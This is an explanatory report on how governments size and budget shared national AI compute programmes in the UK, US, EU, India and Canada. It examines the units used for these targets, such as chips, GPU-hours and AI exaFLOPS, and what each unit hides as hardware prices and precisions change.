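# Shared National AI Compute: Setting Targets and Budgets and Keeping Them Meaningful as Hardware Costs Change

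## What is a shared national AI compute allocation?

A shared national AI compute allocation is computing power for artificial intelligence that a government buys, rents or collects from donors and divides among researchers, public bodies and small companies. "Compute" means processing power, together with the software and data centres that make it usable. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) uses "public compute" for any policy that spends public funds to give particular groups access to compute. States have long run supercomputers for weather forecasting and climate research, but programmes built around AI are newer. The UK, the United States, the European Union, India and Canada all have one.

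These governments state how much compute they will provide as a number of chips, a computing speed, a number of hours or a sum of money. Readers need to know a few terms to understand these figures.

### Chips, speed and hours

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that AI needs. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw video-game images. An AI model is in practice a very large collection of numbers, and training or running one means repeatedly multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while a GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. Other accelerators are commonly compared with Nvidia's H100, a GPU released in 2022.

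A chip's speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it performs per second. National machines reach exaFLOP/s speeds, or 10^18 operations per second. According to the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), a billion people with calculators, each doing one sum a second, would need about 665 years to match one second of the country's 21 "AI exaFLOPS". A speed figure depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. The same chip performs more operations per second on numbers stored in fewer bits, and the UK's figure is for low-precision operations.

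Speed doesn't measure how long a user has the machine. The GPU-hour, which is the use of one accelerator for one hour, accounts for that time. Ten chips used for six hours make 60 GPU-hours, and so do sixty chips used for one hour. Cloud companies charge by the GPU-hour. Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* reports that when India took its first bids, the minister responsible put the average Indian price at about ₹116 per GPU-hour, compared with $2.50 to $3 on the world market.

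Large AI jobs need many chips at once, both to save time and to provide enough memory. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly what an H100 manages in practice, would need 79 years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations. A thousand of them together would need about 29 days. India's programme has produced a model with 105 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, from the start-up Sarvam AI, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). At 16 bits each, those parameters fill 210 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. Training needs several times more memory than that.

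Engineers split a large model across chips, which then have to exchange partial results many times a second over very fast links. A thousand chips spread over twenty data centres therefore cannot do the work of a thousand in one machine, although the chip count is the same. The policymakers and experts whom Davies and Vipra interviewed thought that most researchers and start-ups mainly want small clusters of GPUs for development work. For training jobs that take hundreds of GPUs, a university guide, UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, recommends the US national programme.

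### Three meanings of "allocation"

Officials and journalists use the word "allocation" for three different things.

A budget envelope is the money a government sets aside for a programme over a stated period. The UK, for example, has committed up to £2 billion to public computing by 2030, including over £1 billion for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), its group of shared AI supercomputers. A capacity target is a public commitment to a quantity of computing power, such as the UK's promise to expand AIRR from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030. A user allocation is the share of a machine's time that a programme grants to one project or organisation. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) accepts proposals of under three pages at any time and peer-reviews them about once a month.

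The budget divided by the cost per chip gives the number of chips. Multiplying that number by the hours each chip is available gives the total GPU-hours, and a user allocation is a share of that total. A government can therefore spend its whole budget and still miss its capacity target if chips cost more than it expected. It can also meet the target but leave each project with very little compute if enough projects apply.

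Even in the budget sense, people can dispute whether an allocation was made. The previous UK government planned a supercomputer in Edinburgh, estimated to cost about £900 million. According to the independent site veda.ng, the Labour government that took office in 2024 cancelled it because nobody had formally allocated the money. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes a long argument between the two parties over the original funding. Labour later committed up to £750 million to a new Edinburgh machine.

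### From a pound to an hour of use

veda.ng distinguishes between chips in a national programme that have been announced, ordered, installed, empanelled, assigned or used. In India, "empanelled" chips are a private company's chips that the government has approved for rent under its scheme. Press releases often fail to separate these stages, even though many chips counted at one stage may not reach the next.

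Isambard-AI, the larger of the two AIRR machines, gives a rough idea of how much compute a pound buys. According to veda.ng, it has 5,448 accelerators and cost about £225 million of public money. If all of that was the purchase price and the machine lasts five years, it can provide at most 5,448 × 8,760 × 5, or about 239 million, GPU-hours. That is at most about 1.06 GPU-hours per pound.

No machine delivers all the computing hours it could. Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that maintenance takes 5% of the time, operators grant 90% of the rest to projects, and projects use 80% of what they receive. The pound's 1.06 hours then shrink to about 0.73, and each hour used costs about £1.38, excluding electricity and staff. Utilisation, the share of available computing time that people use, is 72% in this example.

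The stages can be far apart, as they are in India. In March 2024 the cabinet approved ₹103.7 billion, then about $1.25 billion, for the IndiaAI Mission, which covers compute and much else. By February 2026 the agency running it had received ₹4.0 billion, or 3.9% of the approved amount, according to veda.ng, citing a parliamentary reply. That month PIB, the government's press office, reported that more than 38,000 GPUs had been "onboarded".

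Onboarded chips are chips that companies have agreed to supply. In June 2025, the government had approved 34,333 of them and about 17,300 were installed, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. By August 2026, the government had granted 9.3 million GPU-hours to 237 projects, according to ANI's report of a ministerial reply. Running continuously, 38,000 chips would deliver that many hours in about ten days.

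The last stage is use, for which veda.ng cites press reports of 7,418 GPUs in use out of 33,099 that companies had committed. This is hard to reconcile with the 9.3 million hours granted, which 7,418 chips running continuously would use up in under two months. Perhaps the teams building large models hold separate grants, or perhaps "in use" means assigned rather than busy. In either case, the headline count of 38,000 is a poor guide to how much computing Indian researchers have received. When veda.ng compared the American, British, European and Indian programmes in August 2026, it found none that published hours of use in a form readers could compare with the public money spent.

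### Who shares, and how governments supply the machines

Universities and small firms share machines mainly because of cost. At $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, using 500 chips for a month costs about $1 million. A research group might need that much computing once and then spend half a year analysing the results, leaving a machine of its own mostly idle. If the machine is shared, other groups can use it during that time. PIB says limited access to computing power had confined AI development in India to a few large institutions. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes an "acute under-provision" of specialised public machines for AI researchers.

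A survey by the consultancy Technopolis, reported by Salmon, found that national facilities supply just under a third of the computing that UK academics use and meet about 15% of UK demand for advanced computing overall. Technopolis warned that its respondents probably over-represented people who already use those facilities, so the true shares may well be lower.

Governments have three main ways of providing shared capacity. The most traditional is to buy a machine and house it at a university or research centre. The UK did this for the first phase of AIRR, with Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol, and the EU does it through EuroHPC, a joint body that the EU and participating states fund equally. The public owns the machine and bears the loss if it stands idle or becomes outdated sooner than planned.

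India rents its shared AI compute from private cloud companies, which own the chips and bid to supply them at the lowest hourly price. The government pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. It told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that the average lowest bid was ₹115 per GPU-hour. With the full 40% subsidy, the user pays ₹69, close to the ₹65 that the government's Press Information Bureau advertises. So far, the companies have borne the risk that chips sit idle. *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (Business Standard, 2026) quotes an official who conceded in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake" of GPUs in India. In the latest bidding round, for 10,000 more chips, the government will buy five years of GPU time from the winners in advance and allocate it as people apply. This shifts much of the risk of idle hardware back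 to the state and brings the arrangement closer to a purchase.

The United States relies mostly on donations. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads NAIRR and counts 28 partners outside government. Their donations are measured in different units: $24 million of computing on Nvidia's cloud platform, $20 million of credits on Microsoft's, up to four exaFLOPS from the chip company Cerebras, and one million GPU-hours from another partner. Federal agencies also contribute. The Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer, so some of the capacity is hardware that taxpayers had already paid for. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, class both the American and Indian programmes as outsourcing. They say this approach is faster, because a government need not wait years to build its own capacity, but makes it dependent on a few powerful firms. Donors can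 also give less when paying customers want the same chips.

Few programmes use only one method. The UK government, for example, plans to supplement its own supercomputers with rented cloud capacity, partly to cover bursts of demand.

### Long plans and moving prices

The capital costs of computing cover the machine and the building that houses it, and mostly fall at the start. Running costs cover electricity, staff, repairs and software support, and continue for as long as the machine does. Operators commonly plan to replace machines after about five years, which is called a refresh. If nobody has budgeted for the refresh, a country can lose a lot of capacity at once. In July 2025, the UK government admitted that most of its public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months, and promised regular refresh cycles.

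Long lead times make planning harder. The UK government committed money to the new Edinburgh supercomputer in mid-2025 and expected it to come online in 2027. In autumn 2026 the purchase was still under way, and EPCC (2026), the Edinburgh centre that will host the machine, expected to open the service in the first quarter of 2028. Full details of the system will not be known until the purchase is complete. Meanwhile, Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, it would grow about twentyfold between the Edinburgh announcement and the start of service. Chip designers also release new models and rental prices change in that time, so ministers setting a budget in 2025 could not know what chips would cost when the money was spent.

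Ageing also changes demand for hardware that still works. Eight universities in the north of England have shared the Bede supercomputer. The University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026) reports that Bede's funding ran out in July 2026 and that six of the eight agreed to pay for another year, raising Manchester's share from an eighth to a sixth. Manchester researchers are queuing for Bede's newer chips, which belong to the same family as those in Isambard-AI, while its V100s, a 2017 design, have unused capacity. The university is now encouraging its staff to apply for the V100s.

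## How have governments decided how much AI compute to provide?

At the start of the decade, most governments had no method for deciding how much AI compute to provide. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that no country had "sufficient data on, or a targeted plan for" its AI computing capacity. Many had published AI strategies without checking whether they had the hardware to carry them out. The Atlantic Council's *Computing to win*, an earlier essay, lists three questions that no government leader could answer: how much AI compute the country has, how that compares with other countries' compute, and whether it is enough for the country's ambitions.

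The first two questions have become easier to answer. According to The Living Library, the OECD and researchers from Oxford University Innovation have since published a way to estimate how much AI compute commercial clouds offer and where it is located. Outside researchers also now keep lists of large AI machines. Whether a country has enough compute is harder to answer, because that depends on what the country wants to do with it.

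The OECD advised planners to consider capacity alongside effectiveness (including skills and access) and resilience (including security and sustainability). The three co-chairs of the expert group behind this advice came from the British government, the AI developer Anthropic, and Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has recommended that governments insulate public compute strategies from industry lobbying.

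Governments now publish compute figures. Some count in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would match the performance of a given set of chips.

| Programme | Quantity | Money |
|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Research Resource | 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030, up from 21 in 2025 | Over £1 billion |
| EU: AI gigafactories | At least 100,000 H100-equivalents per site | €20 billion fund |
| United States: NAIRR | No single figure | $2.6 billion proposed in 2023; the pilot relies mostly on donations |
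| India: IndiaAI Mission | 10,000 GPUs at first; over 38,000 "onboarded" by February 2026 | ₹103.7 billion, for compute and much else |
| Canada: sovereign compute programme | Set as a budget | C$980 million |

A government can set a target for AI compute by choosing a multiple of its existing capacity, estimating what users will need, matching other countries, or fixing a budget and buying what it can. Most have combined these methods.

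### Multiplying existing capacity

UK ministers adopted their target before the public could see a calculation behind it. The target of 420 AI exaFLOPS is twenty times AIRR's 2025 capacity of 21. The multiple dates from January 2025, when the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, recommended expanding AIRR at least twenty-fold by 2030. That spring DSIT, then the UK's science and technology department, asked data-centre operators, chip designers, cloud companies and investors for information on how to expand AIRR, with replies due by 17 April. The demand model that the government now gives as the basis for the target came out in July, though the consultancy McKinsey, which built it, may have had results earlier.

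Setting a target by multiplying the starting capacity assumes that this capacity was about right. Salmon puts the investment in AIRR's first phase at £250 million, which bought roughly 21 AI exaFLOPS. If researchers needed twice as much in 2025 and their needs grow twenty-fold, they will need twice the target in 2030.

Evidence is mixed on whether initial capacity met demand. DSIT (2025) reports in the roadmap's evidence annex that requests for an AI cluster belonging to UKRI, the national research funder, exceeded the cluster's capacity by 350% in a year. But the consultancy London Economics found that AIRR could meet demand early in its operation, though Salmon reports signs of strain since.

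A target set as a multiple also doesn't specify the cost. AIRR's first phase cost about £12 million per AI exaFLOPS. The expansion is meant to add 399 AI exaFLOPS for a little over £1 billion, or about £2.5 million each. Clifford's plan argued that improving hardware would keep the cost well below twenty times the original. Even so, the cost per AI exaFLOPS has to fall by nearly four fifths for the budget to cover the target, unless private partners pay for part of the expansion, as hoped in the roadmap, or the new chips are rated at a lower precision.

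techUK, the trade body for British technology companies, judged the Action Plan more reserved about publicly owned compute than earlier policy, even though the plan called for twenty-fold growth. The earlier policy had included the original Edinburgh supercomputer project, which was cancelled. According to an unofficial tracker, *UK public-sector AI compute*, 22 of the planned 420 AI exaFLOPS are in place so far, at two sites.

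### Estimating demand from the top down

DSIT commissioned McKinsey to project supply and demand for compute across the UK economy over ten years. McKinsey's model measures both in gigawatts of IT load, the electrical power the computing equipment draws. By DSIT's rule of thumb, a gigawatt runs about a million high-end GPUs at 1,000 watts each.

To estimate supply, McKinsey started with existing data centres and added the expansions that companies had announced. It then used the UK's likely share of investment by the five largest cloud companies to estimate how much unannounced building to expect. The supply scenarios assume different waits for a grid connection, among other things. For the years after 2030, McKinsey mostly extended the earlier growth rate.

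McKinsey estimated demand by converting expected spending into computing capacity. For business use, it began with the value that AI could create by automating work in each industry. It then applied an adoption rate and an estimate of how much computing each kind of use needs to estimate what firms would spend. Dividing that spending by the cost of running a watt of computing capacity gives the capacity in watts. Suppose an industry would spend £95 million. At £9.50 a watt, the annex's estimate of operating costs in London, that would pay for 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 GPUs.

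The calculation for consumer demand is simpler. It multiplies the number of exchanges a person has with a chatbot each day by the compute each exchange takes. McKinsey treated the public sector much like a business, estimating the efficiency gains available from automation and research in public services, healthcare and defence.

Under this method, if the cost of running a watt halves and spending stays the same, estimated demand doubles. The method also counts the computing that organisations would buy if AI delivered the savings McKinsey expects, rather than the computing that proposed projects would need.

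In the main scenario, total UK demand grows from 1.8 gigawatts in 2024 to 9.6 in 2035, within a range of 7.4 to 13.6. The UK government's press release for the roadmap put the growth at 5.7 times, close to this scenario. Public-sector AI is a small part of the total, at up to 0.2 gigawatts by 2030. DSIT converts this into as much as 420 additional exaFLOPS, and writes that the increase "underpins" AIRR's twenty-fold target.

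The two figures agree, but they do not appear to be independent. DSIT describes the 420 exaFLOPS as the amount added by a 22-fold rise in public-sector demand between 2024 and 2030, in the high-demand scenario. A 22-fold rise adds 21 times the starting amount, so demand in 2024 must have been about 20 exaFLOPS, which is almost exactly the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn. McKinsey or DSIT appears to have used the capacity of the two machines as the measure of existing demand. If so, the demand estimate has the same starting point as the multiple.

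The annex also seems inconsistent. In its medium scenario, public-sector demand only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 gigawatts by 2030, while the other passage gives a 22-fold rise. The two passages use different scenarios, but DSIT gives an end point of about 0.2 gigawatts in both, and rounding alone cannot explain the difference.

Most of the public-sector growth in the model comes from running AI in healthcare, whereas AIRR's heaviest users so far are universities, 43 of which have run 414 projects between them, according to Salmon. DSIT concedes that in the high-demand scenario the public sector alone would need nearly all of AIRR's planned capacity, and that the programme could not also meet the needs of education and small firms. Taken literally, the model justifies building 420 AI exaFLOPS for hospitals, public services and defence, but it is little help in estimating how much university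 researchers and start-ups need.

DSIT's headline "compute gap" for the whole economy depends heavily on the choice of demand and supply scenarios. The shortfall in the annex's summary, 5 gigawatts by 2030, comes from comparing the high demand estimate of 8.5 gigawatts with a supply of 3.3. In the combination McKinsey thought most likely, demand is 6.3 gigawatts and the gap is 3. The annex also charts a medium supply scenario that reaches 5.3 gigawatts in 2030, which would reduce that gap to about 1.

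DSIT calls the analysis preliminary and says it is not an agreed government forecast. It also acknowledges that more efficient AI models could lower or raise demand, since they need less compute for each task but may attract more users.

### Asking the users

The department then contracted Technopolis, for £162,290, to carry out a "bottom-up demand analysis" between December 2025 and March 2026 (DSIT, 2025). Technopolis worked with London Economics on a survey of organisations that use advanced computing for AI.

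*UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, a survey form by Technopolis and London Economics, asked respondents who they were, how much GPU computing they used, how much they expected that to grow and what made it hard to get more. It took 15 to 20 minutes to fill in, and each organisation or research group could send one reply. Some of the recruitment was through trade channels, such as techUK's *Call for input*.

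This design has some weaknesses. A bank and a three-person laboratory each count as one reply, so scaling the answers up to the whole country requires assumptions about the organisations that did not answer. People who hope for free computing time also have a reason to overstate their future needs. Users of national facilities are probably over-represented, which Technopolis attributed to the way it invited responses. If those users run larger jobs than others do, scaling up from their answers would overstate the total.

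The study, *Quantifying artificial intelligence (AI) compute user demand*, came out in November 2026. According to Salmon, it estimates current UK demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and predicts 1.1 trillion by 2031.

The current figure is very hard to believe. A year has 8,760 hours, so 33 to 40 billion hours would keep 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s busy day and night. At 700 watts each, those chips alone would draw 2.6 to 3.2 gigawatts, while all the UK's data centres together had 1.8 gigawatts in 2024 for every kind of computing. British users can rent chips abroad, but their demand would still have to be about as large as the total capacity of the American frontier data centres tracked by the research group Epoch AI. *UK public-sector AI compute*, drawing on Epoch's data, puts that total at about 4.1 million H100-equivalents.

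The figure is also inconsistent with the study's own finding that national programmes meet about 15% of UK demand. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours, and Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million a year. Both figures could be right only if the country already had about a hundred machines of that size. The 15% may be a share of users or survey answers rather than hours, or something may have gone wrong when Technopolis scaled the answers up. Until someone explains the difference, planners should not base a capacity target on the 33 billion total.

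The predicted growth is more plausible than the level. A rise to 1.1 trillion hours is 28- to 33-fold, or roughly a doubling every year for five years. DSIT's high-demand scenario for the public sector implies growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Both are slower than the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Emberson estimates for the world's AI computing capacity. If the survey's bias affects today's total and the 2031 total by the same proportion, it cancels out of the growth rate, although optimistic respondents would still inflate that rate.

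Technopolis also used five years of records from OpenAlex, a public database of research papers, to see which academic fields are taking up AI. Uptake grew most in the arts and humanities, by more than 200%. Technopolis concluded that future demand would be spread across many disciplines. That may be right, but a paper can discuss AI without its author using a GPU, and fields that started with few AI papers can grow quickly in percentage terms. The survey's finding that almost half of users work on local or private clusters seems more useful for sizing a national machine. Some of these users would move to a free national service if it had room, and others would stay where their data or software is, so demand for a national service depends partly on what it offers.

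### Matching other countries

In its roadmap, the UK government calls compute a "global race" and promises to make the country "a leader, not a laggard". As evidence, it cites multibillion-dollar commitments to public compute by the United States, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, and more than $300 billion of spending by the largest cloud companies in 2025. DSIT's annex also lists €109 billion in France and $1.3 billion in India.

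Matching other countries' figures makes sense only if those countries have judged their own needs well and the figures measure the same thing. The French and Indian figures measure different things. Most of the €109 billion that President Macron announced for France at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 is private investment. India's figure is public money, but it covers much besides compute. A British minister could not work out from either figure how much shared research computing to buy.

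This approach can easily produce alarming comparisons. *UK public-sector AI compute* compares AIRR's 22 AI exaFLOPS with the American frontier data centres, which by its method have about 16,400, or roughly 750 times as much. As the tracker notes, the American figure covers private companies' hardware and is not a research allocation.

The EU also seems to have taken the size of its gigafactories from private companies. It began with AI Factories, which Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* describes as EuroHPC supercomputers upgraded with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents, for start-ups, researchers and public bodies. A gigafactory is meant to have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents and to train and run very large models. That number may well come from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had recently built a cluster of about 100,000 H100s in Memphis when the European Commission announced a €20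 billion fund for gigafactories in February 2025.

In either case, the Commission chose the size of the sites before it knew who would use them. The European technology think tank interface has urged officials to require each gigafactory proposal to include projected workloads and commitments from users. It also wants proposals to explain what a gigafactory would offer that commercial clouds do not. A site of this size draws hundreds of megawatts, so electricity supply may limit it before demand for compute does. As of May 2026, according to interface, the Commission had not yet issued its call for proposals.

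A fairer way to compare countries is to count only public machines and allow for the size of the economy. In *Estimating public cluster FLOPS vs. GDP* (2026), Colin Raffel, a computer scientist in Toronto, added up the speed of each country's public GPU clusters at 16-bit precision, covering about 80 clusters in all, and plotted the totals against gross domestic product. Larger economies tend to have more public compute. Finland, Switzerland, Italy, Germany and the United States are well above the trend, in several cases because of a single machine, such as Finland's LUMI. Canada is on the trend line.

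Raffel gathered the data by searching the web with help from AI models. He acknowledges that some numbers were hard to determine and that he may have missed clusters. He later learned that Epoch AI had compiled its own list, and the two mostly overlap, which gives some reassurance about his data. He also reports a similar pattern when counting chips or total memory instead of speed.

Using the chart to set a target is also a problem because it shows what machines could do at full speed and includes some that academics may have little chance of using. The American total, for example, includes El Capitan, a supercomputer at a nuclear weapons laboratory that mostly does classified work. Many of the largest machines also divide their time between AI and simulations of weather, materials or nuclear physics.

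The trend line is only an average of what governments have done so far, and the OECD found in 2023 that they had done it without a plan. A country well below the line has reason to ask why, but one on the line may still have too little compute or too much. The line will also move as countries build more. South Korea, for example, says it is installing 50,000 GPUs for its public sector, about nine times as many as Isambard-AI has.

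### Starting from the money

Canada's programme begins with a budget. The 2024 federal budget set aside C$2 billion over five years for a sovereign compute strategy, and Raffel puts funding for the public infrastructure programme at C$980 million. He assumes a complete system costs about C$100,000 per B200, an Nvidia chip newer than the H100. At that price, C$980 million would buy around 10,000 B200s with a combined 22.5 exaFLOPS at 16-bit precision, enough to move Canada from the trend line to the group above it.

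With this method, the government can't promise more compute than it has paid for, but nobody has to say how much would be enough. Raffel's estimate assumes a single large cluster of today's hardware, and the amount of compute changes if the government divides the money among several sites or buys later.

The United States first tried to work out the right budget. Congress created the NAIRR Task Force through a 2020 law, with equal representation for government, universities and private organisations. According to NSF, the task force held 11 public meetings after its launch in June 2021 and twice asked the public for information. The task force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) then set out a plan for a national resource.

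FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, reported a proposed cost of $2.6 billion. The task force based this figure on the recent cost of computing, data, training and software, the amount of use that would meet researchers' current needs, and how fast it expected the research community to grow. This is also a demand estimate, but in dollars. It assumes that prices will stay close to recent levels, or at least that any savings from lower prices will go toward better machines instead of reducing the total cost.

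The budget consisted mainly of $750 million every two years to keep the resources up to date and $55 to $65 million a year for operations. The $750 million payments appear to make up the $2.25 billion that the task force wanted from Congress, although FedScoop describes the $750 million as additional. Three payments come to $2.25 billion, and six years of operations add about $360 million, which gives the $2.6 billion total. The task force therefore planned from the beginning for new hardware every two years, rather than the five years that operators commonly allow.

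Congress had not provided this money when the NSF opened the NAIRR pilot in January 2024, so the pilot started with donations. Donations from Nvidia and Microsoft together come to about 6% of a single $750 million round. The pilot is a different kind of programme from the one the task force designed, and its size and mix of hardware depend on what donors can spare. In September 2026 NAIRR gained an operations centre, which can coordinate the resource but doesn't by itself supply more chips.

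When India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, it set both a budget and a goal of at least 10,000 GPUs. The mission has since onboarded 38,000, nearly four times the goal. Exceeding the goal was easy because the government pays almost nothing to list a company's chip until somebody rents it.

At an average price of ₹115 per GPU-hour, the 40% subsidy comes to ₹46. Running all 38,000 GPUs year-round would therefore cost the government about ₹15 billion a year, or ₹77 billion over the mission's five years. That is roughly three quarters of the budget, which also has to cover datasets, training and support for start-ups. Running the 10,000 GPUs of the original goal would cost about ₹20 billion over the same period, or about a fifth of the budget.

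## What does a target in chips, computing speed or money measure?

Governments describe shared compute in at least six units. Each leaves out something that matters to users, so a government can meet its target and still give researchers little extra computing.

| Unit | What it captures | What it hides | How to meet it without helping users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Amount of hardware | Type of chip, and whether the chips work as one machine | List chips that companies already own |
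| Computing speed (FLOP/s) | Arithmetic the chips could do at best | Precision, memory, networking | Quote the speed at a lower precision |
| GPU-hours | Hardware and time together | Type of chip, and whether anything is running on it | Grant hours that nobody uses |
| Money | Cost to the public | Prices, and the share that goes on chips | Overpay, or value donations generously |
| Megawatts | Size of a site and its demand on the grid | What the electricity runs | Open data halls before the chips arrive |
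| Projects supported | Number of groups reached | Size of each grant | Approve many small grants |

### Chips

A chip count is the easiest of these figures to check, but chips vary widely in performance. The first 168 chips planned for Isambard-AI, Nvidia GH200s, were expected to match about 500 of Nvidia's older A100s on AI work, according to *Design Specifications for AI Research Resource (RR)*, a set of slides from the British research council STFC. A promise of 500 GPUs could therefore mean 500 A100s or, if the government buys GH200s, the equivalent of about 1,500 A100s. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for this, but somebody has to choose how to measure equivalence. If the measure is peak speed, the count has all the weaknesses of a speed figure.

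A count can also include hardware that would have existed anyway. In February 2025, a month before India's compute portal opened, the government reported that companies had offered 18,693 GPUs against its target of 10,000. They had already installed 14,461 of them, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Current status of AI hardware infrastructure* (2025). The programme made these chips cheaper to rent, which is useful, but it may not have added many to the country's stock. (Some bidders may have bought chips because they expected the tender.)

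Some of the chips may also be the wrong kind. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) reports that Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said a major portion of the available GPUs are better suited to inference (running finished models) than to training large models. In the first bidding round, 12,896 of the 18,693 GPUs were H100s, which can do both, so his complaint probably applies more to later rounds.

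### What is an AI exaFLOPS?

Speed figures can be used to compare different chips only if everyone calculates them the same way. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, and Nvidia rates each at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying the two gives 21.6 exaFLOP/s, which appears to be the source of the UK's figure of 21 AI exaFLOPS.

Nvidia's rating assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros. If at least two of every four neighbouring numbers in a model are zero, the chip can skip them and finish in about half the time. Models don't naturally have this pattern, so engineers have to prune a model to create it, and many never do. Without sparsity, Isambard-AI's peak is about 10.8 exaFLOP/s. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, it is about 5.4. For scientific simulation, which usually needs 64-bit numbers, STFC's slides list the machine at just over 0.2 exaFLOP/s, about a hundredth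 of the AI figure.

The slides label the 21 exaFLOPS "8-bit". The UK government's roadmap has a box explaining the unit, but it mentions only calculations per second, not precision. That leaves only the "AI" before "exaFLOPS" to distinguish the unit from the exaFLOPS of ordinary supercomputing, and the word is easily lost. Computer Weekly's *UK government plans to ramp up sovereign computer capacity* omitted it and gave the target as "420 Exaflops". By the usual 64-bit measure, that would be nearly 250 times the speed of El Capitan, a supercomputer at an American weapons laboratory.

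Even the current British total may mix precisions. *UK public-sector AI compute* includes about one AI exaFLOPS for Dawn, whose roughly 1,000 Intel chips have no 8-bit floating-point mode, so that figure probably measures 16-bit performance. The amount is small, but the problem could grow as AIRR buys from more suppliers.

Supplying all 420 AI exaFLOPS would take about 106,000 chips of the type used in Isambard-AI. Newer chips have higher ratings. Google rates its Ironwood chip at 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second (Buntz, 2025, *Hold your exaflops! Why comparing AI clusters to supercomputers is bananas*). Nvidia's specifications rate its Blackwell chips at 20,000 trillion at 4 bits with sparsity, and half that at 8 bits. AIwire's *AI Exascale* instead describes the 4-bit figure as the speed without sparsity. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion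 at 4 bits.

| Chip | Precision | Rated petaFLOP/s per chip | Chips needed for 420 exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GH200 (Isambard-AI) | 16-bit, no sparsity | 0.99 | 424,000 |
| Nvidia GH200 (Isambard-AI) | 8-bit, with sparsity | 3.96 | 106,000 |
| Google Ironwood | 8-bit | 4.61 | 91,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 8-bit, with sparsity | 10 | 42,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 4-bit, with sparsity | 20 | 21,000 |
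| Nvidia Rubin | 4-bit | 50 | 8,400 |

The number of chips that would meet the target varies about fiftyfold. Some of that variation comes from better hardware, but some comes only from changing what counts as an operation. Nothing in the roadmap's box would stop the government from buying 21,000 Blackwell chips, counting them at 4 bits and announcing 420 AI exaFLOPS. The same chips would come to 210 AI exaFLOPS if counted at 8 bits, as Isambard-AI is, which would make the expansion tenfold instead of twentyfold.

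Sparsity also distorts comparisons between manufacturers. Ironwood's rating in the table is only 17% higher than the GH200's, but Google's figure for Ironwood does not appear to rely on sparsity. Without sparsity, an Ironwood is more than twice as fast as a GH200.

Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Raffel estimates that 10,000 B200s would give Canada 22.5 exaFLOPS at 16-bit precision. At that precision, the Canadian machine would be about four times as fast as the UK's Isambard-AI, whose figure of 21 exaFLOPS is for a lower precision.

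The Indian government told parliament in August 2026 that it had ordered an AI system of "around 1.1 EFLOPS" for a data centre in Delhi, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, which does not state the numerical precision. Reaching that speed would take about 280 of Isambard-AI's chips at 8 bits with sparsity, but roughly 30,000 at 64 bits. India's National Supercomputing Mission has deployed 40 machines with a combined 68 petaflops, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). The new system's stated speed is 16 times that of all 40 together, but this ratio means very little if the older figure was measured at 64 bits, as is usual for supercomputers.

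### The dispute over peak figures

Many supercomputing specialists object to quoting peak speeds. In their field, an exascale machine is one that has sustained 10^18 operations per second at 64-bit precision on LINPACK, a standard test that solves a very large system of equations. A peak figure is the number of chips multiplied by the maker's rating, which anyone can calculate before the machine exists. AIwire calls such numbers "unmeasured and contrived" and cites a planned machine with 4,608 Blackwell chips, announced at 90 exaFLOPS. It would have fewer chips than Isambard-AI but over four times its headline speed, and nobody had yet run anything on it.

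A target set in theoretical peak speed can favour a computer that is slower for some kinds of work. In the results that AIwire cites, the American supercomputer Aurora had a higher theoretical peak than Frontier, also American (1.98 exaFLOPS against 1.72), but was slower on the LINPACK benchmark (1.01 exaFLOPS against 1.21).

The usual reply is that AI doesn't need 64-bit arithmetic. Buntz strongly objects to comparing an AI cluster's 8-bit speed with a supercomputer's 64-bit speed, but he argues that lower precision suits much of AI because many deep-learning methods tolerate small numerical errors. In his test on an A100, multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in AI, was about 15 times faster at 16 bits than at 64, with some loss of accuracy, and the numbers took a quarter of the memory. But when he added up millions of numbers at 16 bits, he got no usable answer.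 AI engineers deal with this by mixing precisions, for example by multiplying at 8 or 16 bits and keeping the running totals at 32.

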